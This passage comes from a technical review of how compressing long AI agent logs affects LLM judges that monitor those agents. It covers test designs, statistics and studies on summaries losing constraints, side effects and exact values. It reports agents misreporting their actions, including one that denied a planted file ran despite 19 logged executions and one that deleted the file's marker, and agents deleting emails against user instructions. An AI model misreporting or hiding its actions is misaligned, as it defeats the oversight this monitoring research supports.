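The net fall of 10 hides 34 runs on which the judge's correctness changed. McNemar's test uses only those 34 and asks how surprising a split of 22 to 12 would be if compression were as likely to help as to hurt:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(22-12)^2}{22+12} = 2.94$$

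This gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is weak evidence that compression lowers accuracy. It doesn't show that compression is harmless, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 1. The 22 runs where the verdict became wrong are the ones to check for missing evidence, and the 12 where it became right may show what the judge overlooks in long records.

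Some of the 34 changes may have nothing to do with compression, because a judge can reach different verdicts on identical input. Having the judge read the full runs twice would show how many. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of summaries also become less stable as the input grows, so a fair test should compress each run several times. It should also count successful and failed runs separately.

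The test has a selection problem because it covers only runs short enough to read whole. Longer runs usually need heavier compression, which should increase compression loss, but compression could also reduce reading loss more on those runs. The result on short runs therefore doesn't show whether accuracy would rise or fall on long ones.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report all four counts for a judge that read long agent runs both whole and compressed, but the phone study by Wang and colleagues varied the compression for one judge on the same runs. With GPT-5-mini, 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution gave 91.2% accuracy, while 192 at one sixty-fourth gave 86.6%, at about the same cost. These accuracies don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction, but the *OSReward* results give a better idea. Removing agents' thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by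 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. If every verdict was either pass or fail, about 15% went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right.

An ablation in *What and When to Distill* compares two judges that summarize agent runs, with the summaries used as feedback for training agents. One judge is Kimi-K2.6, which has a 256,000-token window, and the other is Qwen2.5-7B, which has a 32,000-token window. In WebShop, a simulated online store with long pages, agents trained with Kimi's feedback succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Qwen's. The researchers suggest that Qwen's window cut off important evidence, but the judges are also different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of window size.

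The other benchmark makes that explanation doubtful. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with short observations, the gap was slightly larger (86.7% against 76.4%). Qwen2.5-7B is also much smaller and older, which could explain both gaps without truncation. Limiting Kimi to 32,000 tokens would isolate the effect of the context window.

### A planted event

A tester can avoid the selection problem by planting a known event, because they then know the right answer without anyone reading the whole run. The tester inserts the event into a copy of a clean run, compresses both versions and looks for the event in each compressed record. In the invented run, the tester would add the sharing panel at step 62 and make every later screen consistent with it.

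Most planted-event tests so far concern compaction, in which an agent summarizes its own history when its context window fills and then continues from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted user instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in histories of about 100,000 tokens. They combined 50 histories with 15 instructions in each of three settings. On average, the summaries retained 17% of the instructions. Keeping just the last five turns retained almost none, because the instruction came at the start.

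In one setting, retention was about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and declined as they grew to 100,000, although the summaries stayed about the same length. A compressor tested only on short runs would therefore look far too reliable. Another test used 126 constraints already present in coding tasks, and no compressor retained more than 28.6% of them, so the low figures aren't just a result of planting odd instructions in unrelated text.

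The researchers also measured whether an agent followed the instruction afterward. An agent may comply by habit even if it never sees the instruction, so they corrected for that:

$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{without}}}{c_{\text{restored}} - c_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction, $c_{\text{without}}$ is the rate with the full history but no instruction, and $c_{\text{restored}}$ is the rate when the instruction follows the summary. If the three rates were 50%, 40% and 90%, the effective retention $ER$ would be 20%, even though the agent complied half the time after compaction.

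A test of a judge needs the same kind of correction, so Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on clean runs. His planted faults also show how to separate compression loss from reading loss. One model missed four types of fault when it judged the final reply. When he told it to check each step instead, it flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. The model could evidently use the evidence once it had it, so its earlier failures were compression loss. These were simple simulated runs, though, and a long real run could add reading loss.

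### Questions about the summary

Another test is to write questions about the run, have a model answer them from the summary, and check the answers against the full record. Whoever writes the questions should read the full record but not the summary, because otherwise they will tend to ask about what the summary includes. The model should be allowed to answer that the information isn't in the summary, so that it doesn't have to guess.

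Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, used a close relative of this design. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts and stopped one successful run of each at 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Twelve models then condensed the history to about a tenth of its length. GPT-5.6 Sol read each full history without seeing any summary and listed the separate facts that the agent needed to continue, 27.9 on average. It then looked for each fact in the summaries:

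| Result | Share of facts |
|---|---:|
| Preserved | 69.1% |
| Omitted | 25.3% |
| Distorted | 5.6% |

One model produced most of the labels, and people reviewed only a subset. Even so, a survival rate of 69% at ten-to-one compression suggests that the 0.9 assumed earlier for staged summaries was optimistic. If two facts survived independently at this rate, a judge that needed both for a verdict would have them 48% of the time.

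The list covers only what the agent needs to continue, so in the invented run it might leave out the public folder. A list for judging should include lasting changes, prohibitions, failed checks and anything the agent claimed but didn't confirm. With the prompt printed in *CompactionRL* (2026), a model scores a summary's faithfulness separately from its usefulness for continuing, but the faithfulness check still focuses on information critical to continuing.

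Checking a summary's statements against the record doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an omission produces no contradiction for such a check to detect. For example, "The agent filed the invoices" would pass because it is true, even if the summary left out something else the agent did. A prompt in *MEMOIR* (2026) runs this kind of check on an agent's memory and states that it isn't a check for completeness.

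Their solution lets the agent keep working from the full history while another model writes the summary, then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in its next few steps. Among errors that changed the agent's behavior, 88% to 100% first did so within three steps. This check works for helping an agent continue, but it wouldn't detect the loss of the evidence from step 62, because the hypothetical agent never uses the sharing setting again.

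### The decisive steps on their own

To find out whether a judge would decide correctly with the right evidence, a tester can give it the decisive steps directly. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) shows how to divide up the result. In that study, agents ran numerical simulations to answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked the logs to see whether a simulation had produced the right value, whether the agent had then seen it, and whether it had chosen the matching answer. For a judge, we can write

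$$A = s\,c + u$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $s$ is the share of runs whose decisive evidence reaches the judge, $c$ is the share of those that it judges correctly, and $u$ is the share of all runs that it gets right without the evidence. Suppose $s = 0.8$, $c = 0.9$ and $u = 0.05$, for an accuracy of 77%. Delivering the evidence every time would raise accuracy to 90% if $c$ stayed the same, while perfect reading of the present inputs would raise it only to 85%. In this example, improving the compression could therefore help more than improving the judge.

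Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how restoring a missing instruction affected an agent's behavior. The agent had to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until the user told it to. When the user only prompted it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. When the user restated the instruction in the next message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions.

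Missing information therefore explains much of the problem, but apparently not all of it. In some of the remaining sessions, the summary may have misled the agent. In one example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but that count covers an earlier part of each session. A cleaner control would give the agent the full history at the point of compaction, followed by the same prompt to continue.

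Giving a judge the decisive steps also shows it where to look, so the result is an upper limit on what better compression could achieve. Mixing in a few ordinary steps would weaken this hint. The judge should also be given similar selections from clean runs, to show how often it raises false alarms. This test works better for detecting harmful actions than for judging task success, which may depend on evidence from dozens of steps.

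### What summaries of agent runs lose

Compression can damage different kinds of evidence. The examples below come from several variants of the invented run.

| Loss | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The invoice is for $1,240 | The invoice is for $1,420 |
| Constraint | The user said to leave last year's invoices alone | The task is to file the invoices |
| Order of events | The agent checked the totals, then changed one | The agent changed a total and checked them all |
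| Something that did not happen | The agent never reopened the saved file | The spreadsheet is complete |
| Side effect | The folder went from private to public | No mention |
| Claim and environment | The agent says it saved the file, but the screen shows an error | The agent saved the file |
| Invented content | Nobody asked for an email | The next step is to email the totals |

**Exact values.** Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked 26,881 entries from 667 compaction summaries against the outputs the agent had received and the previous summary. Of the 14,444 entries that recorded exact identifiers, at most 3.4% had no source in either the outputs or the previous summary. The check only tests whether an entry contains information from a source, so it may miss a wrong digit, and it doesn't count identifiers that the summary left out. Distortion was more visible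 in *CompAct-Bench*, where 35% to 40% of the failed continuations started from a summary that contradicted the history at least once.

The best evidence is on constraints, and it shows that summaries lose some kinds far more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and looked for them in the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% overall, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. They dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These losses are much lower than the 83% for planted constraints, probably because many of the real ones described the product, though the sessions and summarizing models also differed.

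Losses add up when an agent repeatedly summarizes its history. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The models differed widely. Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Changing how often the agents summarized their history had little effect on the two newer models' task scores, so a good score is no evidence that a summary kept the rules.

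None of these studies separately measures whether a summary preserves the order of events. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) argues that a prose summary erases the links from an output to a decision and from the decision to an action, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. A simple test would be to swap two steps whose order matters, such as asking for permission and deleting a file, and check whether the summary changes.

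**Evidence that something did not happen.** There is no separate measurement of this either. The nearest result, from *CompAct-Bench*, concerns summaries that presented a hypothesis as settled when the agent had not confirmed it. Of the failed continuations that ended before using up their action limit, 56.7% started from such a summary, compared with 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. A judge reading these summaries could believe that the agent had done a check it never did. To establish that an event didn't happen, the judge needs a complete record, or at least a statement of which steps the summarizer searched for it.

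**Side effects.** No study found for this review measures how often summaries of agent runs omit side effects. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why the final report and final state are poor substitutes for the full record. The researchers planted files that could run in place of the program modules an agent meant to use. In one run, the agent reported that the planted file had never run, but an independent log showed 19 executions, so a summary based on the report would repeat the false claim. In another, the agent deleted the marker that the file had left behind, so a summary based on the final files would miss that it had run.

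*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their tool logs, using sessions from a collection of 5,851 real ones. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log, counting only the types of action. This low coverage makes a report a poor replacement for the log, though it isn't necessarily a fault, because users don't want a list of every file the agent opened.

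The researchers couldn't establish how often the reports were false. They used a model to check claims against the logs, then coded 99 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with the model on only 55, for a kappa of about 0.19, and the model accepted 37 claims that they rejected. Anyone who uses a model to check summaries should validate it first, because a lenient checker will make the summaries look more accurate than they are.

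**Invented content.** In Min and Chen's sample, 67.7% of the entries listing unfinished work and 86.1% of those listing pending user requests had no source in the outputs or the previous summary. These figures are upper limits on invented content, and an unsupported entry isn't necessarily false. The original task didn't count as a source, so an entry that correctly restated it could count as unsupported.

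Some of these entries still led to failures. The researchers traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was following an entry in the summary. In 22 cases no output supported the entry, and in 3 an output contradicted it. For example, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend had requested. The instruction in the summary was to send "the comma-separated movie list," and the agent sent every title. A judge reading that summary might think the user had asked for the full list.

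*Slipstream* seems to point the other way, since omissions caused about 90% of the compaction failures it examined. The difference may come from how Min and Chen looked for causes. They started from a wrong action and looked for an entry behind it, which finds harmful additions more easily than omissions. Their summaries also had sections for unfinished work and pending requests, which encourage a model to list some. The 35 failures came from only 10 task scenarios. Both kinds of error clearly occur, and a rewritten constraint can count as either, since it removes the original and adds something else.

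Most of these numbers come from agents continuing a task, so they are limited evidence about judges. In *CompAct-Bench*, agents finished 56.7% of the tasks after compaction, and 68.5% with the best summarizing model. But each agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had left, and over 90% of the failures hit that limit. An agent with its full history might sometimes run out of actions too.

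### Logs that hold only the agent's own summary

Sometimes the log is already compressed when the judge's software receives it. Suppose the invented agent summarizes its first 100 steps and the original steps are then deleted. The judge gets the agent's summary, followed by the last 50 steps in full.

*KVMem* (2026) states the limit formally. Because compaction $C$ discards information, two different histories can produce the same summary:

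$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

In $H_1$ the agent makes the folder public, and in $H_2$ it doesn't. If both summaries record only that the agent filed the invoices, and the last 50 steps are also the same, the judge has no basis for different verdicts. Suppose the folder became public in 10% of the runs that produce this log, and all the others succeeded. A judge that accepted every run would be wrong 10% of the time, and no judge could achieve a lower error rate from the log alone.

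The judge can still check the last 50 steps directly. It can also see what information the agent had after step 100, because information that compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). If the agent then breaks a rule that its summary omitted, and the judge has the user's original instructions from another source, the judge can recognize compaction as a likely cause. The run would still have failed, but the judge could better explain why.

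The judge has only the agent's account of the first 100 steps. If a criterion depends on that account, the result should be "unknown" unless evidence outside the log can settle it. For example, the live folder might still be public, but its current setting wouldn't show who changed it. Nor would the folder show a side effect that the agent later reversed.

Other ways of managing an agent's memory leave different gaps. Semenov and Dorofeev's system always keeps the user's messages, which protects the user's instructions. It also never asks a model to write a summary when space runs out, which avoids inventing content at that point. But to free space, it removes records of the agent's actions before records of its exploration, on the grounds that the effects of actions persist in the environment. A judge needs the action records to know what changed and when, so if the log keeps only what remains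 in the agent's context, it will lose some of the most useful evidence first.

Saving the full history before each compaction avoids the problem. Salle and colleagues tested a version of OpenCode that writes the complete messages, tool calls and outputs to a file and tells the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and on one benchmark it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. But a judge can use such a file even if the agent never opens it. The software could store the file where the agent can't read or change it, and mark which steps each summary replaced. The judge could then compare each summary with the original steps, and the file wouldn't distract the agent.
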